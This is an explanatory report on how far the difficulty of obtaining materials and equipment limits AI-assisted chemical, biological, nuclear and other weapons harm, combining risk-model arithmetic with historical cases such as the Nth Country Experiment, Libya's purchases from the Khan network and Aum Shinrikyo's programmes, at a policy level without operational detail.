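# How far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment limits AI-enabled harm

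## What does it mean to say that materials, not knowledge, limit harm?

AI systems such as chatbots can explain chemistry, biology and engineering to anyone who asks. Governments and AI companies worry that these systems could also help people make weapons, and in 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But someone who knows how to make a weapon still has to obtain the necessary materials, equipment and use of facilities, which is called physical acquisition.

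A common reply to the worry that AI will help people cause harm is that getting materials and equipment is the bottleneck, the step that most limits whether an attempt succeeds. If that is right, extra knowledge changes little, and governments should focus on controlling what people can buy and make rather than on restricting AI models. The strength of this argument varies greatly among nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, explosives and home-made firearms.

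Baking is a harmless example of the problem. A novice with a sourdough recipe but no flour or oven cannot make bread. With flour and an oven, the novice's first loaves will probably still be bad, because judging dough by its feel is tacit knowledge, a practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing.

How much a chatbot helps the baker depends on what the baker already had. Someone with three good cookbooks gains almost nothing from another recipe, but might gain a good deal from a system that can look at a photograph of a flat loaf and explain what went wrong. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI help than the same person could do with other available sources, which are called the baseline. The choice of baseline can determine the result, because the same chatbot looks far more useful when compared with having no cookbooks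 than with having three good ones.

Like flour and ovens, many goods that matter for weapons are sold openly because nearly everyone who buys them has a legitimate use for them. These goods are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and a seller cannot tell from the item alone which use the buyer has in mind. The problem is familiar with precursors, the chemicals used to make more dangerous or illegal substances, because many of them are ordinary industrial goods.

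### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that materials are the real limit may mean either of two things.

The strong claim is that if almost nobody can get the necessary materials, plans are harmless, however good they are and however many people have them. Nuclear weapons are the best example. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that textbooks have explained the physics of fission for most of a century, yet by his count only nine countries have made a nuclear weapon. (South Africa, which built a few and then dismantled them, would make ten.) Enriched uranium and precision manufacturing equipment have not spread as widely as the physics because governments can physically deny them to others.

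Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but that number slightly overstates how much materials limit their spread, since some other countries could build a bomb and have chosen not to. Still, the nuclear record suggests that ignorance of physics isn't the main obstacle for most countries.

The argument works for nuclear weapons because their material is scarce and hard to produce, and states can guard it. Dotterrer argues that the same logic fails for his own subject, competition in military AI, because computer chips are commercial goods sold around the world. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, contrasts nuclear programmes, which depend on fissile material, vast facilities and tightly regulated supply chains, with biological weapons, whose development overlaps heavily with commercial biotechnology. Explosives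 and home-made firearms are even less like nuclear weapons, since some of what goes into them is ordinary merchandise. Accepting the strong claim for uranium is therefore not in itself a reason to accept it for anything else.

The strong claim also requires plans and materials to be independent of each other, which they may not be. If advice helps someone get past the obstacles to acquiring materials, better knowledge directly weakens the material barrier.

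The weak claim is that the difficulty of getting materials slows or deters most people. It allows for exceptions, so a single successful attack does not refute it. That makes it much easier to believe than the strong claim, but also less reassuring. Stopping nine attempts in ten prevents most of the harm if each success would kill a handful of people, but if one success could start a pandemic, the remaining attempt could still cause nearly all of it.

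### From plan to use

Published risk assessments divide the path to a weapon into stages. The names vary, but planning, acquisition, production and use recur. Planning covers choosing what to make, searching for information and doing any design work. Acquisition means obtaining materials and equipment. Production turns them into a working weapon, and use means delivering or releasing it.

Bajema and Zarka, who spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons specialists, describe five stages: research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning a dangerous material into a working weapon) and delivery. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses two broad phases. "Planning and Design" covers the work done on a screen or in a notebook, and "Physical Execution" begins with acquiring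 materials. She adds that much of what a chatbot offers during planning is already widely available without one.

The claim about materials concerns only one of the four stages, and other stages could also limit harm. Bajema and Zarka stress that the process does not end when someone acquires dangerous material. Delivering and controlling the result pose further technical hurdles, many of which remain. So if few people have carried out a chemical or biological attack, that does not by itself show that difficulty getting materials stopped the rest, since some may have had what they needed and failed afterwards.

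The four stages are also a simplification, because the steps in a real project can repeat, run backwards or come in a different order, as Batalis notes. A newer worry is that the stages may merge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a long review of automated research, identifies the distinctive danger as the possibility that one automated system could combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. The stage model assumes that a person has to carry the plan from one step to the next, with a chance of failure each time, so removing that person may also remove some of the protection.

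### Three different physical barriers

The phrase "physical barriers" usually covers getting materials and equipment, having somewhere to work, and having the practical skill to do the work. These three are often listed together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures, and Bajema and Zarka similarly group rare materials, specialised facilities and the recruitment of experts. It helps to consider them separately because AI and government controls affect them in different ways.

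Law can control materials and equipment more directly than the other things needed to cause harm. A government can require a license for a chemical or make sellers check buyers, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. Someone who uses an AI model still has to get any restricted substance elsewhere.

Having a place to work gets less attention. A nuclear programme needs industrial facilities, which are expensive and hard to hide, while some firearms can be made on a workbench at home. Most biological and chemical work falls somewhere between these, and anyone without legitimate access to a laboratory has to find a substitute for its space, safety equipment and privacy.

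Skill is a kind of knowledge, though people class it as a physical barrier because it shows only when someone does physical work. If lack of skill is what stops people, then it is wrong to say that materials, not knowledge, limit harm, and an AI system that teaches well could weaken the barrier without anyone buying anything.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for skill protects against harm. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" groups easy things with hard ones. They borrow a distinction between three types: weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually has not, somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, and communal tacit knowledge is held by a team that has learned to work together. A chatbot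 would presumably help most with weak tacit knowledge and least with muscle memory.

Jia and colleagues then rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Routine handling takes weeks, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years. They accept that novices' lack of expert judgement is a real obstacle, but argue that security professionals put too much weight on basic inexperience. Part of their evidence is the number of people who learn laboratory work, including the roughly 131,500 Americans who earned degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. This shows that the basics can be learned, but it is weaker evidence about a person working alone, since most of those graduates had teachers and a functioning laboratory. However, Jia and colleagues also point to amateurs who have managed at home.

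Brent and McKelvey argue that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons (*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute). By contrast, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares review the controlled studies and conclude that AI has so far helped users mainly with digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Their evidence includes a randomised trial in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks.

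### The barrier depends on who meets it

A lone individual has to overcome all three barriers with nobody to share the work. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help such a person mainly with information and troubleshooting, while expertise and physical execution remain constraints. The weak claim looks most secure for this kind of actor.

An organised group can divide the work. One member may have the training and another the premises, so a missing skill or resource that would stop someone working alone need not stop the group. Chan and colleagues say that groups can turn better information into operational capacity because they pool skills and infrastructure. The same advice from an AI model could therefore be more useful to a group than to an individual.

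An insider, someone whose job already gives them access to dangerous materials or a suitable laboratory, may have most of what they need before they form any plan. Controls on buyers do little to stop an insider, who need not buy anything. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, and that safeguards built into AI models are also less effective against them. Neither version of the claim about materials is much use in this case, and any protection has to come from inside the workplace.

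States can build their own facilities and train their own staff, so the material barrier is serious for them mainly in the nuclear field. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that technically strong states stood to gain the most from AI, particularly from custom systems trained on secret data. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, think that states may see less relative uplift because their baseline is already high, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. These views are compatible because they refer to different kinds of gain. Differences in vocabulary add to the confusion, since Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and "raising the ceiling" for help to people who are already skilled, while the broader definition of uplift covers both.

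According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a RAND report of August 2026 sorts would-be biological attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group up to a state with science close to America's. The RAND team concluded that cutting off information and materials may block a lone person with little training but mostly will not block a well-funded group or a state, which governments have to deter instead. The report covers only catastrophes about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, so these profiles may not apply to smaller attacks or to other weapons.

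All of this concerns what people could do if they tried, and most people do not try. Bajema and Zarka observe that information about biological harm has become more accessible over three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get and to control. The small number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how strong the material barrier is, because a lack of intent would also keep the number small.

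### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) is the nearest thing to an official scientific summary of the question. Its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report states fairly firmly that general-purpose AI systems can give detailed help relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including instructions and troubleshooting, and that novices can find and understand such information faster with them than with internet searches alone. It also credits the systems with some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

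Bengio and colleagues are much less sure how this affects actual risk. They report "substantial uncertainty" because of the material barriers to production and the difficulty of running uplift studies. They say only that "some experts argue" that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices, and they don't estimate how large these challenges are.

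The uncertainty persists partly because a realistic test of whether AI helps people make a weapon could breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the results could also spread dangerous information, and much of the relevant data is classified. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. These tests can show whether people manage a similar procedure, but they provide very little evidence about whether those people could have obtained the real material, because the test replaces it with something safe.

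Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This precaution does not show that the help was enough to get anyone past the physical stages. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the February assessment probably understates what AI can now explain. Its part about materials is less clearly out of date, because a more capable model does not loosen the controls on regulated substances.

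There is still little direct evidence on that part. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended that future evaluations separately measure information acquisition, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, but they did not list obtaining materials.

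## How much can a better plan raise the risk if materials stay hard to get?

With so little direct evidence about materials, analysts who want to know what a better plan would change have to reason from a model. The usual model starts from the fact that an attempt succeeds only if it gets through every stage. To find the chance of success, analysts multiply the chances at the separate stages:

chance of success = planning × acquisition × production × use

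They then multiply again to get the expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Expected harm is a long-run average rather than a prediction. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts as 10 expected deaths, although the actual number would almost certainly be zero. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the danger thresholds AI companies have set for their models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the attempts into the number of people who try and the number of times each tries.

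### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of getting through planning is 0.5, acquisition 0.1, production 0.2 and use 0.5, where each figure assumes success at the earlier stages. The overall chance is 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts.

| Invented case | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
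| Perfect plan | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Acquisition half as likely | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Perfect plan, and production twice as likely | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

A perfect plan at most doubles the overall chance, because planning started at 0.5 and cannot go above 1. Perfecting any stage multiplies the overall chance by one divided by that stage's starting chance, so the maximum increase is twofold for planning, fivefold for production and tenfold for acquisition. Acquisition is the bottleneck in the sense that improving it could raise the risk the most.

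Halving the chance of success at any stage, however, halves the total risk, so in this model a government would gain as much from halving people's chance of planning well as from halving their chance of getting materials. Concentrating on materials makes sense only if the chance of getting them is easier to halve, which is plausible for uranium.

The doubling also depends heavily on the baseline of 0.5. If only one person in 20 could plan well without AI, a perfect plan would multiply the risk by 20, even if materials stayed just as hard to get. So anyone who argues that AI-written plans add little is also claiming that people can already plan fairly well.

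The limit of two applies only if the better plan raises the chance of success at the planning step alone. Advice that also helps someone avoid mistakes in production would raise the chance at that step too. In the table, this makes the total four times its starting value, even though acquisition stays at 0.1. Many of the experts interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) saw no single technical step that blocks every attempt. They described defences as imperfect layers, where removing several at once can multiply the risk.

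### More people trying

A plan can also change how many people try. If ten times as many people make an attempt and each has the same 0.005 chance of success, expected harm rises tenfold even though nobody has become more skilled. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates this "volume uplift" from "efficacy uplift", the increase in an attack's chance of success. A test that measures only how well people perform would miss the extra attempts.

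Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and more than 99% after 1,000. Risk also builds up over time. In an example from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, a 10% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism becomes a 99.5% chance over 50 years.

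Ability and willingness are probably linked. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months and 20%. Even a bad plan might therefore attract more attempts by making success look likely. A plan that is honest about the odds might put people off. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try.

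Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, shows how this can play out with estimated rather than invented inputs. The estimate covers epidemics caused by individuals or groups of up to five people, and multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for equipment
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share who would get past practical obstacles outside the laboratory
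- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points and also gives them good help with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Before any added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people mainly because most of the newly capable people are not specialists. Righetti assumes that non-specialists are much less likely to try, even after doubling their rate in the AI scenario.

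Repeated tries also raise the risk. If production succeeds one time in five, three independent tries give a 49% chance of at least one success, rather than 20%. That overstates the chance for someone who lacks a necessary skill, because they will probably fail in the same way each time unless advice helps them learn from the failure. Each try may also use up materials, so scarcity can limit the later tries as well as the first.

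Righetti assumes that of people who put in at least a month of effort, only 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. These figures draw on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, with how long people stick to diets and gym memberships as a rough check. If they are roughly right, AI could greatly raise novices' overall success rate only if it helped people who give up within a few months.

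### Switching to another route

So far we have treated acquisition as a single number, but people can often get what they need in more than one way. Substitution means switching to another material, supplier or method when one is blocked, and it weakens any control that covers only some of the options.

Suppose that half of all attempts use one route and half use another, that both are equally promising, and that a government completely blocks one of them. The half on the open route carry on as before. Of the blocked half, a share s switch and the rest give up. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is

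1/2 + s/2 = (1 + s)/2

If nobody switches, the control halves the risk. If 60% switch, 80% of the risk remains, and if everyone switches, the control doesn't reduce the risk at all. Real controls have rarely produced either extreme. Switching undoes less of the reduction if the second route is less likely to work. If switchers are only half as likely to succeed there, (1 + s/2)/2 of the risk remains, where s is the share who switch. That is 75% even when everyone switches.

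The formula assumes that a person picks one route. Someone who can try both has a better chance, which is why Anterola and colleagues warn that treating acquisition as a single route understates the risk. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, trying both gives a 0.19 chance. Closing one route lowers this to 0.1, about 53% of the original.

Actual routes are seldom equal. Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) gives terrorist groups four ways to acquire a bomb or its material: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on a black market, and supply by a state. In his numerical example, insider theft accounts for 30% of attempts but 45% of successful acquisitions. If governments closed off insider theft, successful acquisitions would fall by 45% if those groups gave up, but by only about 21% if they switched to the other three routes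 in the existing proportions.

*Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) offers a way to estimate which paths attackers will choose. It makes the chance of choosing a path proportional to exp(−λ × cost), where λ is higher when attackers are better at identifying the lowest-cost path. Higher-cost paths still have some chance of being chosen because people make mistakes. In this model, s depends partly on whether a blocked person can find the next-best option, so good advice could weaken a control on materials without making any single material easier to get.

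### Capable people and the weakest link

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the right overall probability only if each rate describes the people who reach that stage. Rates for the whole population will give an answer that is too low, because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the others.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 can plan, 100 can get the materials, 200 can carry out production and 500 can use the result. If these abilities are unrelated, about five people can do everything. If the abilities overlap as much as possible, all 100 people who can get the materials can also do the rest, which is 20 times as many.

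The second case is a weakest-link model, in which only the hardest step counts. A perfect plan adds no risk, because everyone who can get materials can already plan. Doubling the chance of success at production adds none either, but halving the number of people who can get materials still halves the total risk. This model expresses the strong claim about materials mathematically. It implies less added risk from AI than the multiplicative model does, but an overall risk 20 times higher.

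The truth probably lies between the two. People who got past the planning stage only because of a perfect plan would tend to be less capable than those who got past it without one. Fewer than one in ten of them would therefore go on to get materials, and the total would less than double. Anterola and colleagues account for this by estimating each stage separately for each type of attacker. Murray and colleagues suggest treating an attacker's skill as a common cause of success at several stages.

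Anterola and colleagues argue that even large improvements in planning may not raise the chance of success much while the physical stages remain very difficult. This is right in absolute terms, but an increase from 0.005 to 0.01 still doubles the chance, which matters for a weapon that could start a pandemic. They also consider this limit temporary, because they think automation and design tools are already weakening the physical barriers.

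### Larger harm from each success

The example also held the harm per success fixed, but a better plan could increase it. One way is through "target uplift", the cybersecurity study's term for the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. If AI doubled both the chance of success and the harm per success, expected harm would rise fourfold.

Averages are unreliable here because a few extreme events can dominate them. Most of the published sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risks dominated by extreme events, and recommend modelling them separately.

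### Why published estimates are weak

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need to know how many people try each year and how often they get through each stage, with and without AI. They would need this separately for lone individuals, groups and insiders. They would also need to know what share of people switch when a control blocks them, and the full spread of harm, not just the average.

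For cyberattacks, experts have some incident records to check their judgement against. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether this helps. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three.

There is no comparable record for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues conclude that analysts can observe none of the three main quantities (attempts, chance of success and harm), so nobody can test a model's output against real attacks. They decline to put numbers on biological risk and instead set out what researchers should measure.

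Planning studies give partial evidence of how much a better plan raises the risk. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had experts score attack plans written by non-specialists, without telling the experts who had used AI. The experts estimated the chance of success at each stage, including acquisition, and for the plan as a whole. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. But nobody in such a study tries to obtain anything, so the acquisition scores are opinions about written plans.

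Years without an attack don't help much in estimating the risk either. Thirty years without one would barely distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.1%, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be 74% in the first case and 97% in the second.

Righetti's estimates leave a lot of uncertainty. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to about 13% with it. The low end with AI help is therefore the same as the central estimate without it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave similar central estimates, 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because they were reviewing Righetti's model.

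The result can depend on how many stages the analyst divides the task into. Kwok, in a paper from the University of Ottawa, recounts an argument that the political scientist John Mueller drew from Michael Levi's work. It holds that a terrorist nuclear attack requires 20 steps and that failure at any of them ends the attempt, so even if each step were "not impossible", completing all of them might be nearly impossible. If each of the 20 steps has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is 12%. At 80% each it is 1%, and few experts could say with confidence which figure was closer. Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a task too finely can count the same obstacle twice and leave out ways around it.

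Bunn used far fewer steps and got a much higher estimate of the risk. His example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or material. Each attempt has a 5.6% chance of leading to an attack, which gives a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years. He offered these numbers as one plausible set of values, and noted that the choice of model usually introduces far more uncertainty than the choice of numbers.

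A literature review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) repeats the advice to look for conclusions that do not depend much on particular values. Bunn's 29% depends heavily on them, since halving both the chance of acquiring the material and the chance of turning it into a working bomb lowers the figure to 8%.

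## What does history show about having the design but not the means?

Serious attempts are too rare for anyone to estimate a success rate from them. But in a few cases someone had a design, or the money and staff to get one, and investigators later worked out how far they got. Four are well documented: an American experiment in bomb design, Libya's nuclear purchases, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001.

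### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only published sources. American analysts were worried about the "Nth country", their name for whichever state might get the bomb next, and the project became known as the Nth Country Experiment.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn had new doctorates and no experience with weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and ask for help with computing, but they had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing. The managers feared that the physicists might otherwise learn from a weapons designer's raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track.

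According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the team finished its design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, eventually told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They had passed over a simpler design that they could have finished much sooner, partly because the harder problem was more interesting. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

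The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, at least against able physicists. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which scientists in the Second World War did not.

But the team never had to build anything, because the exercise assumed that the imaginary country had the necessary laboratories and factories. The largest expense was the plants for producing the bomb material, which the final report estimated at about $60 million in the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), objects to headlines claiming that the physicists "built" a bomb, because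 a paper design is nothing compared with producing the material and assembling a device.

### Why fissile material is the barrier

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither exists in nature in a usable form. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, and plutonium is made in reactors and separated in another plant. So few places can make these materials that governments can monitor nearly all of those places.

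The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, does much of the watching. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Inspectors then compare these declarations with what they find on site. These checks are called safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

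The agency also sets itself deadlines. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect within one month the loss of a "significant quantity," roughly enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. Safeguards are therefore meant to detect missing material, while each government is responsible for physically guarding it. The system does not cover the military stocks of the nuclear powers.

An alarm of this kind works only if inspectors can get in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Its director general's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), describes satellite images of regular traffic around a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but inspectors could not enter to check what was inside. By November 2026 they still had not verified Iran's stock of near weapons-grade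 uranium, according to an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The gap had by then lasted 17 months, compared with a goal of one month.

The gap does not show that Iran has moved the material or built anything. But a country that already enriches its own uranium has passed the hardest part of physical acquisition, and the main restraints left are the risk of detection and how other countries would respond.

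Anyone who can't make fissile material has to steal it, buy it or find a state willing to supply it. The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was out of regulatory control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) puts the number that countries reported between 1993 and 2025 at 4,626. Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Another 68% probably were not, and the motive in the rest is unclear.

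Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material. When police or border officials seized material that could be used in a weapon, they usually found only grams. A few seizures involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. Most traffickers seem to have been opportunists with little planning or technical skill, although in the past decade a few looked better organised.

Incidents reported to the IAEA rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. The IAEA attributes the increase to countries reporting older incidents late, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

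Most of the lost and stolen items are radioactive sources from hospitals and industry. These cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could use them to contaminate an area. Nearly 70% of the thefts reported in the past decade happened in transit, and more than half of the sources stolen in transit are still missing. Materials for a radiological weapon are therefore much easier to get than materials for a nuclear one, and the two should be treated separately.

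The database is limited as evidence because it contains only cases that officials noticed and governments chose to report. Nobody knows how many illegal sales succeeded. Still, the cases recorded over three decades mostly involve amateur sellers with tiny amounts, which is about what one would expect if bomb material is hard to get.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya tried to get past the barrier by buying from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on uranium enrichment. Libya at first told inspectors that it had decided in 1995 to pursue enrichment with Khan's help, but the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya's contact with the network began about a decade earlier than it had admitted.

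The Taipei Times (2004) reported that Libya bought hundreds of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and ordered 10,000 more. It also bought drawings of a nuclear warhead, which diplomats thought came from China through Pakistan. The drawings were arguably a better starting point than the Livermore team had, since China had tested its weapons and the Livermore design existed only on paper.

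Yet Libya did almost nothing with the drawings. It told the IAEA that it had never checked whether they were credible or useful. In 2008 the agency concluded that Libya's capabilities were "not suited for the design or manufacturing of nuclear weapons components", as quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By then Britain and the United States had removed what was left of the programme, which Libya had renounced in December 2003.

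Libya seems to have lacked the industrial capacity to use what it bought. Thousands of delicate machines are of little use without engineers who can install, run and repair them, and smugglers cannot supply the years of experience that this takes. Iran began buying centrifuge designs and parts from the same network in the late 1980s, and nearly two decades later it was enriching uranium. Both countries had access to similar goods, but Iran had many more scientists and engineers and put far more work into the project.

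Libya may instead have run out of time. It gave up before most of its order had arrived, and only a few weeks after American and allied officials had diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Historians still argue about how much that seizure mattered compared with years of sanctions and secret negotiation. If Libya had carried on for another ten years, it might have learned to use what it bought. The case therefore shows only that equipment and drawings had not been enough by 2003.

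Libya's case is less encouraging about export controls. The procurement network that the IAEA called "of decisive importance" to Libya's nuclear programme operated for years. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, IAEA investigators traced it to 13 countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Export controls were national laws that varied in strictness, and the network spread its business so widely that no government saw the whole order.

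Governments have since narrowed this gap. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But progress was slow. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for the network, passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010.

Controls on goods also don't stop electronic files from spreading. Officials could fly centrifuges out of Libya, but the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy.

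### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and became a cult that wanted to hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. A University of Pittsburgh lecture cites an estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion. Its leaders recruited young scientists and engineers and bought supplies through front companies. If money and education were enough to produce weapons of mass destruction, Aum should have been able to do it.

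Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its nuclear effort made little progress, though members bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. Its biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone. Its chemical programme produced sarin, a nerve agent, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The subway attack killed 13 of them and injured more than 6,000 people, but the cult had hoped to kill far more on one of the world's busiest rail systems.

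The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes partly to skill. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult had a trained chemist, but a virologist with little experience of bacteria led its biological work. The cult's chemists could also buy the materials and equipment they needed on the open market.

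So the difficulty of getting materials and equipment did little to stop Aum's chemical programme. Later problems limited the harm. The cult struggled to disperse what it made, and it rushed the subway attack because its leaders expected a police raid. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's summary, which includes a warning that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The low death toll is therefore poor evidence that a group like this can't make a chemical weapon.

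The biological failure is harder to explain, and researchers have offered several accounts of it:

- Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks that the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain. He calls getting the agent probably the greatest hurdle to bioterrorism, with spreading it a serious second one.
- Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, agrees about both hurdles but adds the cult itself, since a paranoid and sometimes violent organisation is a bad place for sound scientific judgement.
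- Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, stresses intangible obstacles, and argues that secret programmes suffer more from them because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading.
- Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, found that every reported biological effort had either failed or never existed, and that much of what people had written about them was wrong.

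Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) looked at the nuclear and chemical work, and blamed fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership there too. But the same leaders ran the chemical programme, which did produce a working weapon, so bad management alone can't explain why biology went so much worse. Some of the difference must come from biology itself or from the people assigned to it, and we can't separate these with only one group to study. Bleek thinks the cult had so many problems that solving any one would probably not have been enough.

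The cult decided not to order from legitimate collections of microbes, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace the order. If so, record-keeping deterred the cult before anyone had to refuse it a sale.

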